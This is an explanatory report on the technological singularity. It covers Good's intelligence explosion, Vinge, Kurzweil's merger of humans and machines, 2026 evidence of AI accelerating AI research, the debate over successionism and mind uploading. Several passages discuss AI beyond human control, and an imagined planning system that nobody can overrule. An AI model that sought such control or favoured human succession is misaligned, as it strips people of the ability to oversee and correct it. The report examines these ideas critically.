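# What survives the singularity: humanist and posthumanist accounts of humanity's place in later intelligence

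## What the singularity is and what the rival accounts disagree about

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which minds smarter than ours drive technological change beyond human prediction and control. Mathematicians and physicists use "singularity" for a point where a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop giving answers. Futurists borrowed the word for a point in history beyond which forecasting fails. Most of them expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, but they disagree about what would exist afterwards. Their expectations include human civilisation joined to its machines, individual people running on new hardware, human values preserved by something other than humans, artificial descendants, an intelligence with nothing human in it, and humans much as they are now.

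### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress accelerating, not of superhuman minds.

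They came in with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
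3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position, and so is the one after it. If each does what it is able to do, intelligence climbs away from the human level in an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers omits that condition when he quotes the passage, though human survival may well depend on it. Good worried at least as much about not building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century.

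Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why a machine could design one better than itself, which Good had left implicit, and restated the argument as three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that superintelligence will follow soon after that, meaning a mind as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. "Soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only if no war, loss of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

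Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which requires no gain in intelligence. If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule out infinite speed, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are close to those limits.

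The last step of Good's argument has a gap, because a series of ever better machines can still level off. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 and so on, improvement never stops, but no machine ever gets more than about 22 per cent ahead of the original. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow in the way an explosion requires. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at a steady 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

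Thorstad thinks research mostly goes the other way, getting harder as the easy discoveries are used up. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research in the United States paid for more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it paid for less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, and they made up the difference by adding people and money. Steep growth also doesn't always last. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity by 2026.

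These figures come from human researchers, whose brains stayed the same while the problems got harder. Good's machines get better at research, so the dispute is over whether their ability rises faster than the difficulty. Nobody has shown that it would over several orders of magnitude. Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with the people predicting the explosion, which seems right, but he does not claim to have disproved their prediction.

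The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its present name in a 1983 magazine piece and spread the idea with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the paper, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued partly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speed would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals.

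Vinge thought that most speculation wrongly pictured superintelligence as a sped-up human mind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. The minds that worried him would differ from ours in kind, which he thought made their actions hard to foresee, an idea the philosopher David Roden later developed. Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would end up with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

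### Three schools under one name

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, dates he repeated in 2024, and he places them in a history of six epochs that ends with intelligence filling the universe. This confidence is hard to reconcile with Vinge's account. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in a 2007 blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, arguing that people were using the word "singularity" for three separate theses.

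Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict dates. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that every advance so far came from human brains, and that improving on those brains will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart, just as nobody could predict a chess computer's next move without playing at its level. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than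 one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. It also means assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the work, which the explosion school denies.

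Kurzweil extrapolates from smooth curves, so he can describe the far future in some detail. A strict follower of Vinge has very little basis for describing it, or even for saying that humans will be gone. For Yudkowsky's school, what survives depends largely on the goals the first self-improving machines happen to have, because there may be no second try.

The schools also leave open who becomes more intelligent. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become aware, large networks that become aware together with their users, links between person and machine so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first clearly produces a separate being. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification and thought it was probably the easier route, because engineers can build on a working human mind without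 first having to understand it. It would also let people take part in the change.

Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would also be safer than building separate machines, but by his own account he did not find it so. One of his reviewers thought that enhancing individuals could create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with a core of "fang and talon". Enhanced humans would be closer to us than separate machines, but they would not necessarily be kinder to unenhanced humans.

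### Whether an explosion has begun

In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. They may mean something looser than Good did, since Altman described one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That year people in Silicon Valley also seriously debated the view that humanity should hand the future to AI, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch had named successionism.

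The companies base such talk on how much of their own research AI now does. GovAI's policymaker briefing, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would occupy its staff for days. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* adds that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adopts. Claude also improved at the narrow task of making AI training code run faster, from threefold speed-ups in mid-2025 to 52-fold. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

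The best outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. Days earlier, in the paperwork for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR's team worked for eleven weeks with confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but stressed how uncertain that share is.

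Outsiders cannot check much of this. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, blacked out the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. But METR (2026) had already criticized the company in May, when it concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. Some critics also think that Anthropic's progress follows its spending on computers, which has grown even faster. METR is confident that extra computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but this answers only part of the criticism, since a laboratory also uses computing power for experiments.

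Even taken at face value, a single doubling in speed is not an explosion, which would require each speed-up to produce another at least as large. Nobody has yet published evidence of such a series. According to Știrile ProTV, METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own at the essential stages of training a model. The figures concern software, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the software feedback loop from two slower ones, in which AI improves chip technology and then chip manufacture. If the software loop stalls, the chip loops might still produce an explosion, but the need to build factories would slow it.

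Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. The pseudonymous invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, argues that a crude self-improvement loop already exists, because AI agents help to build the practice tasks on which the next models train. That can be true even if the loop can't sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's study appeared. The study weakens any claim that nothing unusual is happening. METR also found no clear obstacle that would slow progress over the coming year. As of late 2026, AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one leading laboratory, but whether the process can sustain itself is unknown.

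### Humanist and posthumanist accounts

Humanism, in the broad sense, holds that human reason, dignity and freedom matter most, and that human judgement is the final authority on what is good. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. It often continues humanism, since someone who wants a longer life and a sharper memory usually wants a person to have them. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is no longer human.

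"Posthumanist" is more ambiguous. In the humanities it usually refers to critical posthumanism, an academic movement that criticises the humanist picture of people as self-governing, rational creatures set apart from animals and machines. That criticism applies to people as they already are and doesn't depend on new technology. In arguments about the singularity, a posthumanist is someone who thinks that what matters, or what will in fact endure, does not depend on anything distinctively human. A person can be a posthumanist in one sense and not the other. A literary scholar may reject the humanist picture and still be appalled at the thought of machines replacing people, while an engineer who longs for a machine successor may hold the humanist view of reason in its purest form.

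From here on, this report uses "posthumanist" as it is used in arguments about the singularity, and refers to critical posthumanism by its full name. A humanist account holds that the future is good only if something human survives in it, such as persons, their civilisation or their values. This definition is broad enough that a galaxy of digital minds without living bodies could satisfy it, provided the minds were still people or still cared about what people care about.

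The definition of a posthumanist joins two claims with "or", one about what will endure and one about what matters. The first is a forecast, and the second is a value judgement that no forecast can settle. A doctor can be certain that a patient will die without thinking it a good thing. People can also disagree about what would count as survival, even when they agree about every event and about what is worth wanting.

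Vinge's essay takes up all of these. He forecasts that the singularity will come if it can, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country that bans it only leaves it to others. He holds back from judging its value, and suspects that the new era will be too different to fit the old frame of good and evil. On survival, he thinks a mind that never grows could not live forever in any sense worth having, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. But a mind that does grow will one day look back at its original self, and Vinge wonders what fellow-feeling it could still have with that self. More facts about the mind might not settle whether the original person has survived, because the doubt is over which facts count.

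### Who decides and who feels

Succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the leading form of intelligence, also needs to be divided into kinds. In 2026 the essayist L Rudolf L, who opposes it, distinguished two. In control succession, AI rather than people makes the decisions that steer the future. In experiential succession, AI rather than people or animals has the experiences that make the future good or bad. He does not object to every form of AI control, and calls it reasonable to think that machines nobody can corrupt might allow better government than layers of human officials. He objects to the view that humans should not be choosing at all, even about their own lives. One reader replied that control is a matter of degree, since anyone who lives in a democracy with a market economy has already given some of it up and gained other powers in exchange.

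Those who hold power in a future society may differ in kind from most of its conscious inhabitants. In an imagined year 2400, eight billion healthy people live on Earth, where they fall in love and write poetry. A planning system that feels nothing decides what gets built, where people may settle and which laws apply, and nobody can overrule it. On a station near Saturn, a council of twelve humans decides everything, and the other inhabitants are forty billion conscious programs that obey the council.

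On Earth, control succession is complete and experiential succession has not started. The station by Saturn is nearly the reverse: people are firmly in charge, but machines experience almost all the enjoyment and suffering. Someone who cares only that human lives go well may have no complaint about Earth, while someone who cares about self-government will think humanity has lost what matters most there. If the station's forty billion programs turn out to feel nothing, then its twelve people are the only ones there who experience anything, and experiential succession never took place. Control succession on Earth has happened whether or not the planning system is conscious.

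## Human and machine intelligence spreading together through the universe

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines rather than be replaced by them. In his account, a single civilisation, partly biological at first and then almost wholly artificial, spreads out from Earth and makes the matter it reaches capable of thought. He insists that this civilisation survives the singularity and remains human throughout.

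### The six epochs

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) tells the history of the universe as a history of information, divided into six epochs. In his account, evolution builds each new epoch using the previous one's way of handling information.

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form and join into molecules, whose structure holds information.
2. Biology: DNA stores the instructions for building organisms, and so keeps a record of what has worked.
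3. Brains: animals recognise patterns, and humans go on to build models of the world in their heads.
4. Technology: people combine abstract thought with a useful thumb and make devices that process information outside the body.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence.
6. The universe wakes up.

Kurzweil holds that humanity is still in the fourth epoch. The singularity begins with the fifth and continues into the sixth, when intelligence rearranges the matter and energy around it to compute as densely as physics allows. Matter arranged this way is called computronium. Kurzweil uses "waking up" to mean more than a large amount of computation, since he expects the result to be "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

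Cosmologists usually leave intelligence out when they predict how the universe will develop. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) called this a mistake. Large asteroids hit Earth every few tens of millions of years and have changed the course of evolution, but he expected people to see the next one coming and destroy it, getting the outcome they want without breaking any law of physics. He thought intelligence would shape the universe in the same way on a far larger scale. In his account, intelligence first grows inward by computing with ever finer pieces of matter, then grows outward when that becomes too hard. He thought it would fill the solar system some time in the twenty-second century.

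### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects all this so soon because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance in technology provides better tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. By 2002, as Kurzweil pointed out, they set the main specifications and let computers work out twelve levels of detail underneath. Better computers also attract more money for research, so he expects the growth rate to rise. By his figures, the computing power that a given sum buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one year by 2002.

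He also claims that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade, and from this he derives his best-known number, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. The sum works if every year in a decade is counted at the pace reached by the decade's end. The first decade is then worth 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. A pace that rose smoothly would give about 14,800. This difference matters much less than how a "year of progress" is defined. Kurzweil can measure computing in calculations per second per dollar, but for progress in general he relies on lists of milestones.

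Kurzweil plots these milestones by how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to follow. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, partly because of how the graph is laid out. If one milestone happened a thousand years ago and the next has already happened, the gap between them cannot be longer than a thousand years. People also record recent inventions in finer detail, so a list that gives the personal computer and the web an entry each may give all of agriculture only one. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same trend, but people in modern times drew up all fifteen, so the lists may well share this bias.

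The record for computing is much firmer. Kurzweil agrees with critics that exponential growth in any single technology levels off, but he argues that another technology then continues the trend. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then the transistor, already in use in radios, took over. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in this sequence and expects three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. This history is a fair reason to expect a successor, but the speed of growth also matters. In 2005 he put the doubling time for information technology at about a year and expected it to shorten. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reported in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, which is one doubling every sixteen months. Yearly doubling over the same period of roughly eighteen years would have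 given a factor of about 260,000. Computing has kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time has lengthened since 2005 instead of shortening as his theory predicted.

### Joining brains to machines

Kurzweil thinks a merger of human and machine intelligence must end with the machine part in the majority, because only that part can grow. Signals travel through a brain at about a hundred metres per second and through a machine at close to the speed of light. A skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections. Once machines work inside the brain, the biological part stays the same while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. In 2005 he expected the merger to happen through nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. Billions of them would work in the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons.

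In that book, he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and the singularity in 2045. In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps these dates and the six epochs, with the fifth beginning when a machine passes the Turing test. He predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, adding layers of virtual neurons. The artificial part of a mind will then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, he expects people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold", with AI as a part of them rather than a competitor. His plan still includes nanotechnology but now relies more on the cloud.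 He also warns that if humanity handles the change badly, its survival is in question.

On this timeline, machines reach the human level by 2029 and go well beyond it in many fields, but people connect their brains to them only in the following decade, with the help of superhuman AI. For some years, then, machines more capable than people exist and hardly anyone has merged with them. Unless somebody keeps those machines safe by other means during that time, there may be no merger.

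### Why Kurzweil calls the result human

Kurzweil defines humans as beings whose nature is to keep trying to get past their physical and mental limits. On this definition, a woman who adds a million artificial neurons to her brain is doing something thoroughly human. He thinks people who fear the loss of some vital quality are picturing the clumsy machines they know, and that later machines will surpass the subtlety of the best human traits. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're going to be funnier, we're going to be better at music."

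Kurzweil's definition of humans by their drive to exceed their limits is too broad. If machines killed everyone in 2050 and then spread across the galaxy, always pushing past their limits, they would fit it at least as well as we do. The definition also fits some people badly. A fisherman who is content with his village and boat has no wish to extend his reach, and nobody would call him less human for it.

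Kurzweil also argues from ancestry. Our civilisation already consists of people and machines together, the new minds will grow out of it, and he expected engineers to design them by working out how the brain works. He concludes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". But descent shows that something survived only if we can say what was inherited, since birds also descended from dinosaurs and humans from fish. Engineers built today's language models by training them on an enormous quantity of human writing rather than by scanning brains, so the models descend from us through culture. That may matter, although a system can learn how people write about love without loving anyone.

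Kurzweil also relies on the merger being gradual. Some people already have neural implants, and nobody thinks the implants have turned them into machines. If one small addition leaves a person human, the next should too, so there would be no particular moment at which humanity ends. The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes. Small steps can show that there is no sharp border between two things, but the things at either end may still be very different. He further argues that an individual person is a pattern of information and can outlast the material that carries it.

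### One part in a billion

Kurzweil's own forecast shows how different the two ends would be. He chose 2045 on the basis of a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year, it adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all those brains, every year.
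3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars then adds 10³⁵ in a year, a billion times as much as all those brains.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, found no clear reason to place the singularity at the third step, since the second step might be disruptive enough if it happened. The group also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's new machines with the entire stock of brains. Including older machines would make the biological share even smaller.

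In 2045 brains would supply about one part in a billion of the total, which is like one second in nearly 32 years. Kurzweil's other forecasts make the biological share even smaller. In 2002 he thought that perhaps one part in a trillion of intelligence would eventually be biological. In 2005 he expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century, a ratio of roughly 10²⁴. Kurzweil (2008), in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, predicted 10⁶⁹ calculations per second by 2100, which makes the ratio 10⁴³. The 2005 and 2008 forecasts for the end of the century differ by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

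The date also looks doubtful. To get from the second step to the third, computing has to become a billion times cheaper, which takes thirty doublings. They fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s only if each takes about five months. At the sixteen months per doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2024, they would take forty years and end in the 2070s. To meet the date at that rate, the world would have to spend about a million times more. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) reports that he was still giving the billionfold figure. The later book's "many millions-fold" describes how far people extend their own minds, not how much machinery the whole civilisation builds.

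Calculations also do not amount to intelligence. The 2024 book mentions a Google cloud system that performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023. By the older estimate this equals roughly two thousand human brains, but the system plainly lacked the intelligence of two thousand people. Kurzweil accepts that software matters even more than hardware, and argues that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially. These points affect when the biological share becomes tiny, but it will eventually do so if machines keep improving and brains do not.

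A civilisation could reasonably be called human if biological people set its goals and machines only carried them out, even if those people were a tiny part of it. The captain of a container ship, similarly, commands it without supplying any of the power that moves it. But Kurzweil estimates that an artificial brain would think at least a million times faster than a human one. In the second it takes a person to say yes, the machines would have the equivalent of more than eleven days to think. They would waste most of their ability if they waited for permission, and Kurzweil does not claim that they would wait. He expects them to serve unenhanced people devotedly, using a trivial part of their intellectual power.

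So "human" has to describe the machines themselves, since it can hardly refer to the biological part of this civilisation or to that part's control over the rest. The machines might be human because they are people who once had biological brains, or because they care about what people care about. Kurzweil's merger therefore depends on whether persons or values can pass into machines, because otherwise the civilisation of 2045 would be human only in its ancestry.

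### Cosmists, Teilhard, Huxley and Tipler

People hoped for something like the sixth epoch long before there were computers. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, inspired the thinkers now known as the Russian cosmists. He taught that humanity's common task was to bring all its dead ancestors back to life through science, and to settle other worlds because Earth would not have room for them. He believed every person had to survive in the flesh. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky also wanted people to fill the cosmos, but he cared less about the body and expected our descendants to turn into more perfect beings.

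Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that human minds were forming a layer of thought around the Earth, which would draw together until it united with God at what he called the Omega Point. He held that people would become more fully themselves in this union rather than dissolve into it. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced Teilhard's main book to English readers, wanted a version without God. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he proposed that our species should transcend itself by developing the possibilities of human nature, while remaining human.

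The American physicist Frank Tipler turned the Omega Point into a cosmological theory. In a 1994 book he argued that if the universe one day collapsed, life could draw unlimited energy from the collapse and perform infinitely many calculations before the end. The last minds would use these calculations to recreate everyone who had ever lived. Four years later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against a collapse.

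Fedorov and Tipler wanted everyone who has died to be brought back to life, and Teilhard wanted each person to remain distinct. In Kurzweil's account, intelligence can fill the universe with very few of today's people included. In the 2002 talk, he left open whether that intelligence will be many beings or only one.

### Distance, silence and purpose

The speed of light allows this expansion but makes it hard for the spreading intelligence to stay together. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years, a short time compared with the age of the galaxy. A message takes 100,000 years to cross, and a reply takes as long again. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, the message alone would seem to take 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe. Even a signal from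 Earth to Neptune, which arrives in about four hours, would seem to take more than four centuries. Colonies separated by such long subjective delays would probably grow into many civilisations with a common origin.

The speed of light also ends exponential growth. Once a civilisation has turned all the matter within reach into computronium, it can grow only by expanding into new space, and the sphere it can reach grows in radius by one light year per year. Doubling the sphere's volume requires increasing its radius by about 26 per cent, which takes 26 years when the radius is 100 light years and 2,600 years when it is 10,000. Kurzweil himself expects the law of accelerating returns to hold only until intelligence has nearly saturated our part of the universe.

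Kurzweil hopes that wormholes or something similar will let intelligence travel faster than light. In 2002 he calculated that it could then fill the whole universe within 300 years. He assumed that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold each decade, which multiplies it by 10⁹⁰ over thirty decades, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bits. Kurzweil called this a conjecture and admitted that nobody had convincingly sent information faster than light. The slow version of his sixth epoch does not depend on exceeding the speed of light.

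If intelligence can fill a solar system so quickly, it is strange that nobody else seems to have done it. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that our galaxy contains about a million technological civilisations, and Frank Drake, who devised the formula for such estimates, put the number around 10,000. Many of them should be millions of years ahead of us. Kurzweil thinks a civilisation needs only about 250 years to go from sending messages on horseback to saturating its solar system with intelligence. After that it should produce so many signals that we could hardly miss them. One civilisation might destroy itself or choose to hide, but he finds it incredible that all of them did. He concludes that these other civilisations don't exist and that we are first. Tipler had argued similarly from the absence of visitors, and thought it a good reason to stop listening for signals.

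This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that each civilisation fails or hides for its own reasons. If a million civilisations each had a one in a thousand chance of spreading, it would be almost impossible for none of them to spread. The reply doesn't work if they all stay quiet for the same reason. Travel between the stars might never be worth the effort, for example, or growth in computing might always stop well before it fills a solar system. The silence is evidence that civilisations are rare or that they do not expand as Kurzweil predicts, but we cannot tell which from the silence alone. Kurzweil keeps his prediction about expansion and drops the assumption that other civilisations exist.

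Another objection is that the universe has no purpose. Kurzweil calls its saturation with intelligence "the destiny of the universe", and he is struck by how precisely the laws of physics permit complex life. But he also cites the usual explanation, that only such a universe could contain anyone to notice, which doesn't require a purpose. Effective accelerationists look for a purpose in thermodynamics instead. Kurzweil's claim is easier to defend if "destiny" just means what will happen. He does say that a universe full of intelligence could decide whether to keep expanding, so any goal would belong to the minds in it.

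Those minds would still need a reason to want this expansion. Kurzweil (2003), in *The technology of universal intelligence*, was asked whether the expansion of intelligence is an end in itself, and replied, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." Elsewhere he says that information is sacred and that death is a tragedy because it destroys all the information in a person. This is a good reason to save people and libraries, but a much weaker reason to convert a lifeless moon, which already contains plenty of information.

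### Whether the vision is hostile to humanity

Some critics, including the poet and critic Adam Kirsch in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), think the whole project is hostile to the people it claims to elevate. Kirsch compares transhumanists with a movement he calls Anthropocene antihumanism, whose members believe that people are ruining the planet and that it would be better off with few or none of them. The two movements want very different things, but Kirsch argues that both look forward to a world without us and attack what humanists value. He also thinks that no organic body, however enhanced, could survive a journey between the stars, which would mean that biological people could not take part in any spread through the galaxy.

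Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as a physicist, is more hostile. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he attacks Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and life in space. He argues that humanity's worst problems are social and that more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. He also considers Mars a poor refuge. Even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, he would rather be on Earth, because people on a Mars base without supplies would certainly die.

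Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer and committed transhumanist, replies to both books in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). The essay is openly polemical, especially about Becker. He thinks Kirsch is mistaken about evolution, which can produce new forms without destroying old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared, and birds did well in the age of mammals, so posthumans could likewise live alongside ordinary people. Even if our biological form disappeared, he argues, our values might survive, whereas extinction would end every further choice. He concludes that Kirsch's humanism and transhumanism are much closer to each other than either is to antihumanism, which Kirsch pairs with transhumanism.

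Ćirković is right that the two movements differ fundamentally, since one wants more minds in the universe and the other wants fewer people on Earth. But his biological argument shows only that coexistence is possible. Bacteria survived as a group, but most species that have ever lived are extinct, including every other human species. He also brings humanism and transhumanism closer together by defining transhumanism as any view that knowledge can improve the human condition, a definition broad enough that it would include most doctors and schoolteachers.

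Ćirković replies to Becker that a Mars colony would need supplies only at first, and that social arrangements should count as a kind of technology too. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. But a firm trying to build something impossible, such as a perpetual-motion machine, could still ruin its investors and poison a river. Ćirković's complaint that Becker offers no alternative is stronger, because when Becker asks what people should hope for, if not an immortal future in space, he answers that he doesn't know.

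In 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres, another critic of transhumanism, claimed that merging with machines amounts to being replaced by them. Kurzweil's figures partly support this. A civilisation that is one part in a billion biological could lose that part and carry on almost as before. It would then look much like one in which machines had taken over, as in Hans Moravec's forecast that robots will be our heirs. The histories would still differ, because people who merged would have chosen to change and lived through it, rather than dying or having no descendants and being replaced. Anyone who cares about people as well as outcomes has a reason to prefer merging.

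That reply assumes that people could refuse. Kurzweil raises this worry himself in an imagined conversation between Molly, a woman of 2004, and George, an AI of 2048. George promises to revere her if she stays biological. She answers that she will be his "revered pet", and she expects "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side", because her body uses matter that could run a billion faster minds. Kurzweil tells her that the entire biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so keeping it would use very little of either, and he compares this to protecting the rain forest. Molly is not reassured, because she thinks people are protecting the rain forest badly.

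Suppose Molly joins after all, and decades later, when her mind has grown a millionfold, her biological brain stops working. The rest of her mind goes on planning, remembering her childhood and making her jokes. Merging was a way for Molly to survive if she is still alive at this point. If she has died, Torres is right about her, and the replacement began with her first connection.

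## Whether a person survives uploading

Whether Molly is still alive depends on whether a person can outlast the brain she was born with. If people can, some of those alive today might live through the singularity themselves, instead of leaving the future to machines or distant descendants.

Chalmers arrives at this possibility by asking what place humans could have in a world with superintelligent machines. He finds four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means living with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because they or we have moved into a virtual world. He likens it to a society that ignores all progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with machines that outclass us. He doubts this could work when the machines think so much faster, and fears it would make our lives less significant, though it might be more attractive if the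 machines valued our happiness above everything else. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves and live with the machines as peers.

Chalmers is stating a preference here, and someone happy to live among far cleverer minds could reasonably choose inferiority. But anyone who wants to keep up must overcome the slowness of neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, thought that even a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Chalmers likewise thinks that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological brains in the end. They would do this by uploading, which means copying or transferring a brain's working organisation to a computer.

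Nobody can upload a human brain yet, so the methods are speculative. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three. Technicians could freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and build a computer model from the record. This would destroy the original brain. They could instead insert tiny devices that learn to imitate one neuron at a time, take over its work, and move on to the next until no neurons are left. Or they could scan a living brain without harming it, though Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of doing so in enough detail.

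Even if the technology worked perfectly, the patient might not survive, because the upload might not be conscious or might be conscious but someone else. The second problem can arise without the first. If you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, the twin would presumably have experiences just like yours, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead.

### The pattern view

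Kurzweil and Moravec both hold the pattern view of identity, on which a person is a pattern of information. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that most of our cells last only weeks and that even neurons exchange their molecules. This turnover is real, though he overstated it somewhat, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. He reasoned that if anything about him persists, it must be the pattern.

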